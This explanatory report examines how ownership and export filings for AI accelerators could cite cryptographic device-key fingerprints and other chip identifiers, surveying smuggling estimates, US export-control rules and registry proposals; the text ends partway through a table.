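# Binding ownership filings to the cryptographic identities of AI accelerators

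## Why ownership filings and chips need a shared identifier

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI workloads, most often a data-center graphics processor (GPU). An ownership filing is a report to an authority or registry that identifies the holder of certain accelerators or records their transfer. Large AI models need thousands of accelerators at a time, so governments that want to know who can build such models, or that forbid chip sales to certain countries, have an interest in reliable filings. To trust a filing, they must be able to check it against the hardware. The filing and the chip must therefore share an identifier, and the chip must be able to prove that the identifier is its own. The usual candidate is a cryptographic key that never leaves the chip.

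Suppose a reseller files a sale of 64 accelerators of one model to a named buyer. Some months later, an inspector finds 64 accelerators of that model in the buyer's data center. If the filing records only the model, quantity and buyer, the inspector can't use it to tell whether they are the same 64.

The inspector cannot tell whether the accelerators in the racks are the ones in the filing. Suppose the buyer sold 20 of the originals abroad in the second month and filled the empty slots with 20 accelerators of the same model from another shipment, which a sister company will borrow back for its own inspection. The count is still 64, and the model name is still right because every unit of a model has the same one. The inspector has established that the racks hold as many chips as the filing lists, but the authority wants to know whether they are the same chips, and here only 44 of them are.

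Counting chips reveals a plain shortfall. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling study from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites press findings that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could catalogue the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The two totals don't identify the roughly 50,000 missing GPUs or show where they went. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that his company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A buyer can also hide a shortfall from a count by borrowing enough hardware before the inspection.

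Reading the serial numbers on the labels is better than counting, as long as the labels stay where the factory put them. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes an American case in which smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to loosen labels and serial numbers.

### The scale of smuggling

Interest in the problem has grown because accelerators that the United States bars from export keep reaching China. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into the country through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to about 1.09 million.

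The same study's more widely circulated figure, 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million), counts H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100 chip's. It is higher than the chip count because much of the smuggled hardware was newer and faster than an H100. A registry holds one entry per chip, so the chip count is the relevant figure for filings.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. One method started from indictments and press reports of diverted chips and scaled up the count to account for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one sells. The medians were roughly 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates probably include some of the same chips, and Epoch AI's range for the share of diversion that is ever detected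 is 10 to 80 percent.

Other estimates fall on either side. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated a median of around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts to 1.5 million units of one model or 2.1 million of another. These unit counts are a loose upper figure at best, because SemiAnalysis has not confirmed that the gigawatts cover only the rated power of the chips themselves, as the conversion assumes. Nvidia says diversion is trivial. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put it at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Court cases include only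 the diversion that prosecutors found, whereas Epoch AI's median, which tries to include the rest, is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

Improving the current paperwork would not narrow these ranges much. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but dollar totals can't be used to trace it to particular machines. Smuggling also accounts for only part of what is unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

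### What a filing has to name

A filing can record a stock (the accelerators a company holds today) or a flow (a transfer of accelerators from one company to another). The registry outlined in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relies on flows, with chip producers, sellers and resellers each reporting their transfers. If every transfer is reported, each company's stock can be calculated from the flows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the resulting chain of custody, from fabrication to destruction, to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

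Whether it reports a stock or a flow, the filing has to identify specific objects, and "chip" is an imprecise word for them. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. One or more dies go into a package, a sealed unit that in a modern accelerator also holds stacks of fast memory. The package sits on a board, which supplies power and connections, and several boards go into a server, the machine that resellers ship and operators run.

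NVIDIA warns in the manual for its GPU management tool that several GPUs on the same board may share one board serial number. A filing that lists 32 serial numbers and one that lists 64 GPUs could therefore describe the same hardware. A repair shop can also move a package to a new board, after which the old board's serial number no longer identifies the right chip. An identifier meant to track the chip has to be built into the die or the package.

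### Keys, signatures and certificates

Anyone who has read a serial number can repeat it, so rigged software on the buyer's servers could report the 64 serial numbers in the filing regardless of what hardware was installed. An inspector can instead check for a cryptographic key, which the buyer cannot copy.

A chip's cryptographic identity is a pair of very large, mathematically linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key can be shared with anyone. The chip uses its private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. Today's computers cannot work out the private key from the public one.

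Public keys are too long to be convenient in a form, so a filing would cite a hash of the key instead. A hash is a function that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives that string too. The hash of a device's public key is its key fingerprint, which is 64 characters long with a 256-bit hash. Among n chips there are about n²/2 pairs, and the two chips in each pair have the same fingerprint by accident with probability 1/2²⁵⁶. The chance of even one match among all 20.2 million frontier chips is therefore about 2 in 10⁶³.

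None of this shows who made the chip, because anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop. The manufacturer fills that gap with a device certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model. (Why one should believe the manufacturer's own key is a matter of certificate chains, which come later.)

Back in the data center, the inspector's laptop generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the first accelerator. The chip signs the nonce together with a record of the firmware it is running. The nonce is new for each check, so the buyer can't reuse recorded answers. The laptop checks the signature against the public key, checks the certificate, hashes the public key and looks for the resulting fingerprint in the filing. After checking all 64 accelerators this way, the laptop shows 44 fingerprints that are in the filing and 20 that are not.

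This exchange is an attestation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI systems, describes it as cryptographic proof of an accelerator's identity and configuration to a remote party, who need not trust the host (the server around the chip). That is most of the appeal for an inspection, because the company under inspection owns the host. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out the standard names for the roles, which come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The accelerator is the attester, the inspector's laptop is the verifier, and the export authority that acts on the result is the relying party.

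Binding ownership filings to chips depends on each chip's private key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that when chips report their own location, anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. A stolen key would also let another device answer an inspector in place of a chip that is no longer in the building.

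### Genuine, named in the filing, owned by the filer

People can easily read too much into a successful attestation. Whether the chip is genuine, whether it is the chip named in the filing, and whether the filer owns it are three separate questions.

A chip is genuine if it was made by the stated manufacturer and is the stated model. A device key is good evidence of this, provided that the certificate is sound and the key has not leaked. But all 64 accelerators in the buyer's racks are genuine, including the 20 replacements, so an authority that asked only for proof of genuineness would approve them all.

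Identity is the claim that a particular chip is one the reseller listed, rather than another of the same model. A device key can support this claim only if someone recorded its fingerprint in the filing at the time of sale. Without that entry, the inspector has 64 valid proofs but nothing to compare them with. For this reason, proposals such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) call for each chip to receive a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, before the first sale.

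The key establishes that the filing and the racks disagree, but finding out who is responsible takes ordinary investigation. The 20 unmatched fingerprints might mean that the buyer swapped the hardware. They might equally mean that the reseller copied the wrong list or shipped different units from the ones it reported.

Ownership is a legal relation between a company and a thing, so a device key can't show who owns a chip. The chip computes the same signature for its owner as for a tenant who leases it, a lender who has seized it as collateral, or a thief. Evidence of ownership comes from contracts, invoices and the signatures of the two parties to a sale. Even if all 64 fingerprints had matched, the buyer could still have sold the whole installation to a foreign company the week before and stayed on as its caretaker, and the attestation would have been the same.

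An accelerator's cryptographic key ties an ownership claim to a specific chip. Two companies that both claim "64 accelerators in Johor" may mean different machines, and both may be right. But if both file the same key fingerprint as sole owner, at least one filing is wrong, and a registry can detect this without an inspection.

### Who sees which identifier

A shared identifier is harder to arrange because the companies along the supply chain mostly do not already use one. Each identifies the same chip by whatever number suits its own work. In his Senate testimony, Huang said Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which add other firms' components and supply the finished systems to data centers and cloud providers. ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'* quotes him as saying that "there are sources of leakages" along this path.

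| Actor | What it handles | Identifier it normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry (the factory that makes the silicon) | Wafers and dies | Wafer lot, wafer number and position on the wafer, which the electronic chip ID (ECID) in the die typically encodes |
| Chip designer | Dies, packages, often boards | ECID, the serial numbers it assigns, public device keys |
| Board and server makers | Boards and servers | Board serial number, their own server serial number |
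| Reseller | Servers in boxes | Server serial number, model, quantity, order number |
| Operator | Running servers | Board serial number, and the GPU's software identifier |
| Regulator | Documents | Company names, model, quantity, value |

The board serial number can be read in more places than any other GPU identifier. According to NVIDIA (2023), it is available from a sticker on the card, from the driver software and, on many servers, from the management controller, a small separate computer used to administer the machine. NVIDIA's tools also report a GPU UUID, but it is not on any physical label, so a warehouse clerk cannot read it from the outside. People who handle the hardware therefore prefer the serial. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for server repairs, notes that either number will identify a failed GPU but the serial is easier to search for.

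A device key has the same limitation as the UUID and a worse one, since proving possession of the key requires the chip to be powered on. The reseller in the 64-chip case probably never unpacked the servers, so it could have included 64 key fingerprints in its filing only if a company further up the supply chain had provided them with the goods. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so a registry could collect identifiers at the source from very few firms. Resellers and operators, whose filings would have to include those identifiers, are far more numerous.

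## What ownership filings record today and what proposals would add

The US government already requires exporters of advanced accelerators to identify the companies involved in each sale with some care, but exporters describe the hardware by type and quantity. The inspector in the 64-chip case had that sort of description and was left counting racks.

### Papers at the border

Suppose the reseller ships its 64 accelerators, eight to a server, from the United States to a data center in Malaysia. As the exporter, it sends the government an electronic filing before the shipment leaves. The Foreign Trade Regulations, the Census Bureau's rules for these filings, require it to name the parties and enter a tariff code, a short description of the goods, a quantity and a value. For controlled goods, it also enters an export control classification number (ECCN), the code for an entry on the US list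 of controlled items. None of these fields identifies an individual chip or server.

Export filings have stricter rules for used cars. The exporter must enter the vehicle identification number, which is unique to that car, and the number of its title, the state document that proves ownership. This is meant to stop thieves from shipping stolen cars abroad. The filing therefore links a specific car to its ownership record, while a filing for eight servers worth perhaps two million dollars gives the number of servers without identifying each one.

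Some sales also need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. Under the August 2026 application rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, an applicant to export AI chips must attach a purchase order and give the total processing performance (TPP) of the goods. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any 64 H100s total roughly 1.01 million, so the figure doesn't identify which chips are being exported.

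BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the quantity on the purchase order, so what it approves is an amount of computing power for a named buyer. The same supplement is more exact about ships. An applicant who wants to export equipment for a vessel under construction must normally give the hull number, which picks out one ship. (Aircraft under construction need only a type and model number.)

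BIS could require identifiers as a condition of an export license without rewriting the general rules. It has had more occasion to set conditions since January 2026, when it began reviewing certain chip exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says these exports are subject to "strict conditions". A condition requiring exporters to list key fingerprints would cover only licensed shipments, but those include the ones that worry the agency most.

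Some applications also need a signed statement from the end user. For goods with a nuclear use, the end user certifies that it will not use them for prohibited purposes and will get US authorization before re-exporting them, with a few exceptions. For high-performance computers bound for certain destinations, the end user signs a security safeguard plan. These promises are only as specific as the description of the goods they cover, and "64 units of this model" would still describe the racks after a swap.

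BIS collects serial numbers for some computers. The rule *High performance computers*, as it stood in the government's online eCFR in July 2026, covers exports of powerful machines to a group of destinations called Computer Tier 3. The exporter must send BIS a report by the end of the month after the shipment, with the end user's name and address, the air waybill or bill of lading number, and the quantities "listed by model numbers, serial numbers" and performance. The exporter also certifies that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

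A serial number of this kind belongs to the computer, so a report on the eight servers would contain eight numbers, and the buyer could remove GPUs without changing the serial numbers. The list would still give an inspector more information than a total. The rule also shows that BIS can require exporters to list individual machines, as it has for years.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027. The rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration and never enforced, and replaced it with narrower controls.

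Under one of the new controls, a company needs a license to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. BIS decides case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

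The requirement for the five countries does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent that does. The price of this exclusion is a monthly report to BIS under a new section of the export regulations, § 743.10. National Law Review lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
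- the ECCN, down to the paragraph
- the product name and SKU
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

This list does not include serial numbers, device keys, key fingerprints or anything else that would identify a single chip. The SKU (stock-keeping unit) is a seller's code for one configuration of a product, and every unit of that configuration has the same code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reasonably refers to "detailed product information", but the details identify only the product.

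If the buyer in Malaysia is the subsidiary of an American cloud company, the 64-chip sale falls under the exclusion and becomes an entry in one of these reports. The entry would list the reseller, the subsidiary, their parent companies, the country, the classification, the model, the TPP, the quantity and the date. If the SKU is for an eight-GPU server, the quantity would be 8 rather than 64, though BIS could work out the number of chips from the TPP or the server's specification. If the buyer later sold 20 of the chips and replaced them with 20 others, every field in the entry would still be true.

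| Document | How it describes the goods | Identifier of a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic export filing for accelerators | Tariff code, description, quantity, value, ECCN | None |
| Electronic export filing for a used car | The usual fields, plus vehicle and title numbers | Vehicle identification number |
| License application for AI chips | Purchase order, quantity, total TPP | None |
| Post-shipment report for high-performance computers | Model, serial number, performance | Serial number of the computer |
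| Monthly report under § 743.10 | ECCN, product name, SKU, TPP, quantity | None |

Law firms disagree about who has to file the monthly report. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) assigns the duty to the exporter, WilmerHale to the supplier, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) to "the exporter, reexporter, or transferor". The summary in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns it to the American recipients instead. It is more likely that the seller has to file, since three of the four firms read the rule that way and the report consists of facts about a sale that the seller already has.

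The difference would matter if BIS ever asked for device keys. The recipient can switch the machines on and have each chip prove its key, but it is also the party with a reason to substitute chips. The seller would depend on fingerprints supplied with the goods, and would need them quickly. Exporters of high-performance computers get a whole month to report, but the seller's report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a sale on Monday 30 November 2026 would have to be reported by the next day.

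### Duties that stay with the hardware

The rule's lack of a chip identifier is odd, because BIS also used the rule to attach obligations to accelerators long after their sale. A second new control, § 744.24, requires a license for hardware destined for certain data centers anywhere in the world. It covers data centers that give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share workloads as one system.

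According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS may require a license when a data center rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to such customers, even if it imported the accelerators lawfully. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, although the machines stay in the same building under the same operator. The obligation falls on whoever possesses the hardware, including a company that had no part in the original export.

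An operator might therefore hold 2,000 identical H100s, only 800 of which arrived under a license that permits a certain use. An inspector could not identify those 800 from the fields listed above. The operator's own purchasing records might identify them, if the operator kept the serial numbers and the inspector trusted the records.

BIS requires far more detail about companies than about chips. A supplier must find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The same control can require a license when the data center serves an acceptable customer that trains AI models for a Chinese one. If the data center will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the matter before the sale. These checks produce a detailed account of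 who owns or controls a buyer, but they do not identify which chips the buyer holds.

BIS also could not add up the monthly reports to find out what each company owns, because they cover only sales to American-headquartered firms into or within five countries. If the cloud company later moved its 64 accelerators from Malaysia to Japan, it would not trigger a § 743.10 report, because Japan is not subject to the license requirement and the company would have no exclusion to claim. The running total for Malaysia would then remain 64 too high. The reports also omit sales inside the United States, which are not exports, although a smuggler may well start by buying accelerators there.

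Ownership can also change without a shipment. The export regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. If the cloud company sells its machines to a finance house and leases them back, it keeps using the same racks for the same work, so arguably no transfer has occurred, even though the machines have a new owner. A takeover of the cloud company arguably isn't a transfer either. The report names the ultimate parent on the date of the sale, which may have changed a year later.

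Some of the rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority to control remote access, since the agency earlier advised that the export regulations do not cover providing computing power as a service, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access has not become law. The monthly report is a much more ordinary requirement for an export agency, because it is a condition for shipping physical goods without a license. Commenters who want the report to include serial numbers or fingerprints can propose them before the comment period closes.

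### The Chip Security Act and Malaysia's plan

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, comes closer to a register. Legislators introduced it in both chambers in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Its main provision would require covered chips to have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. License holders would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip was no longer at its authorized location or with its authorized user.

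The bill as introduced would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user, and require license holders to supply the information for that record. The record would show current holdings, which sales reports can show only if they are complete. Each product would need its own entry and therefore an identifier, but the provision does not specify which identifier to use. Either a board serial number or a device key would satisfy the wording, but only a device key would make it possible to verify cryptographically that an entry belongs to a particular chip.

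The Secretary would not have to use the power. The record would also name an end user, who may be a tenant, so it would not establish who owns the hardware. If the bill is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Malaysia's plan of November 2026 would require data centers there to disclose the GPUs they import, giving investigators a second account of the trade, from the importing side. Customs statistics already provide two accounts of trade between Malaysia and China, but only in dollars. If US sellers reported shipping 5,000 accelerators to a Malaysian data center and the data center disclosed 4,200, officials would know that 800 were unaccounted for. If both filings also listed the same identifier for each accelerator, officials could identify the 800.

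The two sides would have to agree on that identifier beforehand. They would also have to account for the many data centers that rent floor space and power to customers who bring their own servers. A disclosure by the operator of such a building would record where the GPUs are but could attribute them to the wrong company.

### What the registry proposals would cover

Researchers have proposed registries that would track a chip through every sale, and what a registry would record depends partly on why they want it. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) begins with the problem of checking how companies train large models. Under his scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and inspectors would later examine some of the chips and compare the snapshots with the company's account of its training. A company with a large stock of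 unlisted chips could evade these checks, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain to prevent such stockpiling. His registry therefore has to be nearly complete and identify individual chips, because an inspector who selects a chip must be able to tell whether the company has handed over that one or a less incriminating substitute.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a CNAS working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, has the narrower purpose of stopping smuggling, and recommends a chip registry and inspections of randomly selected chips. A registry for export enforcement can leave out chips that stay with domestic companies, though it would then miss the first sale in a smuggling scheme that starts domestically. It does need to cover resale abroad, because a chip that the manufacturer sells to an honest buyer may reach a smuggler only on the second or third sale.

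Of these, the transfer-based registry in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* would place the reporting duty on the widest range of parties. An operator that sells its old machines would have to report like any chip producer or reseller, though it may never have filed anything before and may not think of itself as part of the chip trade. The rules would also have to define a sale. Leases, seizures of collateral and mergers all change who controls a chip, and a transfer registry that overlooked them would gradually become inaccurate.

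A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), focuses on where accelerators are kept rather than on their sale. It would require clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in declared, monitored facilities. A single cluster of the 64 accelerators would be well over that limit, but four lots of 16 in separate buildings would each be exactly at it and so would not be covered. If the holders later combined the lots, a filing that recorded only the size of each lot would not reveal the change. A list of identifiers would at least let inspectors trace the combined cluster back to the four lots.

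*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a chain of custody that runs from fabrication to destruction. Both ends are hard to record. If a registry accepts an owner's word that a chip has been scrapped, a smuggler can easily close the entry with a false report, so a report of destruction needs evidence, such as a witness or the remains of the package with a legible identifier. At the foundry, some dies fail testing and never become products, so registering every die would fill the registry with objects that nobody can usefully own. Starting at the first sale would avoid this, but chips could then disappear from the factory unlisted.

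These proposals agree more on the need to track chips than on what to write in the identifier field. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is the most specific of those discussed here, as it calls for a cryptographic identifier at manufacture. But a rule that every chip must have such an identifier, which binds a few manufacturers, is different from a rule that every seller must cite it, which binds everyone who later sells a chip.

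### The burden on honest firms

Companies object that filing requirements burden those who obey the law, because distributors hire staff to complete filings that smugglers can skip or falsify. The complaint has some basis in the current rules. Holland & Knight expects the November rule to create "a significant new compliance burden" throughout the supply chain. The monthly reports apply to sales to American-headquartered firms, the buyers that BIS was willing to excuse from a license.

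Filings that identify individual chips would help investigators trace smuggled accelerators even if the smugglers filed nothing. Smugglers have to get the chips from somebody, and the early sales are usually made by legitimate companies. If those companies record which chips they sold and to whom, the records remain when a later owner doesn't file. When police seize one of the chips, or an inspector finds it in the wrong building, they can use its identifier to find the last company that reported truthfully and the buyer that company named. Today's reports list quantities rather than individual chips, so investigators can't use them to trace a particular chip, even when the seller reported honestly.

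This works only for chips that somebody eventually examines. An accelerator in a Chinese data center that admits no outside inspectors may never be matched to a filing, even if its first seller filed carefully. The registry could still help show that the chip is missing from its declared site, but someone would have to go there and check.

Identifiers would add modestly to the work BIS already requires. A seller that must investigate its customers' owners, and sometimes its customers' customers, could attach a file of 64 fingerprints comparatively easily if the manufacturer supplied the file. Copying the fingerprints by hand would risk errors, because nobody can spot a wrong character in a 64-character fingerprint by looking at it. An honest reseller that made such a mistake would appear to have shipped a chip it never reported.

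## Identifiers from the die to the server

A manufacturer that wants to give sellers a file with one line per accelerator must choose which identifier to list. By the time a GPU is running in a rack, the foundry, the chip designer and the server maker have all assigned numbers to it or to the hardware around it. Each number belongs to one object (a die, a package, a board or a machine) and stays with that object if someone takes the hardware apart. The example here is one of the reseller's 64 accelerators, an Nvidia H100 on its way to an eight-GPU server in Malaysia.

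### A number burned into the die

Each H100 begins as one of about 60 identical dies on a silicon wafer. If chips later fail in customers' machines, engineers want to know whether the failed chips came from the same wafer or from the same spot on many wafers. They can find out if each die has a number that records its wafer and position. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) describes this tracking, from wafer to field, as the purpose of a basic electronic chip ID (ECID).

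The common ECID format comes from the IEEE 1149.1-2013 standard, which revised a 1990 standard, usually known as JTAG, for testing chips on an assembled circuit board. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the ECID includes the manufacturing location, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. A chip maker can add the speed and temperature grades that the chip passed. Counterfeiters replace the markings on cheap chips with those of expensive ones, and a buyer can catch this by comparing the grade in the ECID with the grade on the package.

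An ECID might amount to "lot 48213, wafer 7, column 3, row 5", which takes up little memory. Foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25, so one lot of H100 wafers has about 1,500 dies, and 20 million dies would fill about 13,300 lots. The lot number then needs 14 bits, the wafer number five, and the position six if the factory numbers the dies from 1 to 60. The total is 25 bits, about a tenth of the length of a key fingerprint, though real formats leave room for more. Unlike a key fingerprint, an ECID in this format can be guessed from another chip's ECID, because dozens of dies from the same wafer have the same lot and wafer numbers.

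The factory writes the ECID while it tests the wafer, before packaging. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, explains that the number is stored in one-time programmable fuses. The tester blows a fuse to change a bit from 0 to 1, and nothing can change it back. Someone with electrical access could turn 0101 into 0111 but never into 0001, so they could ruin an ECID but could rarely turn it into another chip's. To write a number of their choice, they would have to strip away the package and rewire the die with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. The post argues that a laboratory could recognise a chip that had been opened and resealed, but nacicankaya found no published demonstration of one of the proposed tests, which looks for traces of acid.

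To read an ECID, an inspector connects a reader to the chip's test access port, which has four pins and an optional fifth. The reader sends an instruction through the data-in pin one bit at a time. As IEEE's working group explains, the instruction selects a circuit inside the chip, and the reader then shifts the result out, also one bit at a time. The instruction for an ECID is ECIDCODE, and the result is the number in the fuses. The chip's package stays closed, and IEEE-USA InSight put the cost of the tools at less than $250 when the standard came out. But the chip needs power, and in most servers the inspector has to open the machine to reach the pins.

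An inspector could not count on reading an H100's ECID this way. ASSET InterTech, which makes test software, lists ECIDCODE among the standard's optional features, so a chip can comply without a readable ECID. C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group, predicted that most digital chips would have an ECID within five years of the standard gaining a foothold, but that forecast doesn't show that any particular chip has one. One catalogue now marks the standard, IEEE (2013), as withdrawn, and another as historical. This doesn't affect chips that already follow it, though a regulator might hesitate to cite it in a new rule.

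The blogger infers that TSMC puts an ECID or something similar in every chip, because the company needs one to track manufacturing problems. This is probably right, but Nvidia may not let outsiders read the number. None of the publicly listed queries that software can send to an Nvidia GPU returns an ECID.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, lets customers look up the die in some of its chips without using the pins. A customer scans a barcode or types in a serial number, and AMD returns a signed file that includes the lot, the wafer, the die's position on it and the factory. AMD says only that the service initially covers its silicon components, which may or may not include its AI accelerators. The service shows that a chip designer can link the serial number on the outside of a product to the die inside. However, the signature is AMD's rather than the chip's, so it proves only that AMD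 has a record of such a die. A customer who scanned a copied barcode would receive the same file.

Reading the ECID from the pins is better evidence, but not proof. The chip returns the same digits to every reader, so a small circuit hidden on the board could return them too.

### What the driver reports

The H100 can prove one of its identifiers, the device key, by signing an inspector's nonce with the key's private half. Software on the server can fetch the GPU's certificate and signed attestation report through the NVIDIA Management Library, which NVIDIA describes as an interface for monitoring and managing data-center GPUs. Operators use the same library to look up most of the other identifiers. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the library's reference manual, defines each of these.

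For everyday work, software mostly refers to a GPU by its UUID (universally unique identifier), a string of hexadecimal digits in five parts. NVIDIA describes the UUID as globally unique and immutable, and says it "does NOT correspond to any identifier printed on the board". The board serial number matches the tag on the board, so an inspector should expect to find the serial number on the hardware and the UUID only through software. If a sticker shows a UUID, someone other than NVIDIA probably put it there.

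The library can also return a 64-bit Per Device Identifier (PDI), which NVIDIA says is unique to the GPU. NVIDIA's definitions don't connect the UUID or the PDI with the ECID. All three might come from the same fuses, but a registry could not calculate one from another and would have to record each one it used.

A UUID can also identify part of a GPU. An operator can use Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to divide an H100 into as many as seven isolated parts so that several customers can share it. Each part has its own UUID for as long as the division lasts. If the buyer divided all 64 accelerators into seven parts each, a script that didn't exclude the parts could collect their 448 UUIDs in addition to the 64 for the GPUs.

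Several other numbers in the library describe only a GPU's position, though they look like identifiers. The index numbers the GPUs in a server from 0 and may change when the server restarts. The PCI bus ID is the GPU's address on the server's internal data connection, and the module ID is its place on the baseboard, the board that holds all eight GPUs. If a technician puts a different H100 in the same place, it gets the same module ID. The numbers also repeat from server to server, so a filing that listed module IDs for all 64 GPUs would contain the same eight IDs eight times.

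All these answers pass through software on the buyer's server. The UUID in the hardware may well be immutable, but an operator could install a doctored copy of the library that returns any UUID. The signed attestation report does not have this weakness.

### Boards, servers and racks

In an eight-GPU server, each H100 package sits on its own small board, called a module. Nvidia gives the module a serial number of at most 29 characters, which the management library returns as the board serial number. This number should match the physical tag, so an inspector can compare the two. A mismatch means that someone has changed the tag, the stored number or the software that reported it, or that the tag was wrong from the start.

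The library returns a serial number for products that have an infoROM, a small memory on the board for configuration and error records, so the number is probably stored there. NVIDIA calls the serial number immutable, but it also describes the infoROM image as "flashed on the board", and flashing is the ordinary way to rewrite a memory. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its definitions what would stop someone with the right tools from flashing a different serial number. Until it does, a registry should assume that the stored number is harder to change than a sticker but easier than a fuse.

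A board serial number doesn't always identify a single GPU, because a board can hold more than one. Nvidia's software once let programs select a GPU by this number, but Nvidia now tells developers to use the UUID instead. On a board with two GPUs, the old function returns an error.

The eight modules plug into the baseboard, which connects them to one another and has its own serial number. The server maker assigns another serial number to the complete machine. Manufacturers usually put both numbers on labels and in small memory chips. Service tools can often rewrite the stored copies, because a technician who replaces a server's main board has to transfer the server's serial number to the new board. Despite this weakness, the server serial number suits resellers well, because it is usually on the shipping box.

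Operators name their racks by row and position in the building, or use the rack maker's serial number. In the newest systems, Nvidia designs the whole rack as one large computer, with servers built as trays that slide into a chassis. For GPUs from Blackwell (the generation after the H100's) onward, the management library can report the chassis serial number and the GPU's slot and tray position. This helps operators find a GPU among thousands, but if they moved it to another chassis, the library would presumably report the new chassis instead.

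Some rack equipment can now have a cryptographic identity too. NVIDIA publishes identity certificates for the switch trays of its Vera Rubin racks, the generation after Blackwell. Switch trays carry data between the GPUs. The published list does not include the compute trays, which hold the GPUs, or the rack as a whole. Even if it did, a compute tray's signature would identify only the tray, unless the signed message also listed the GPUs inside.

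| Identifier | Who assigns it | Where it is stored | Who can read it, and how | Can someone rewrite it? | Can the GPU prove it by signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
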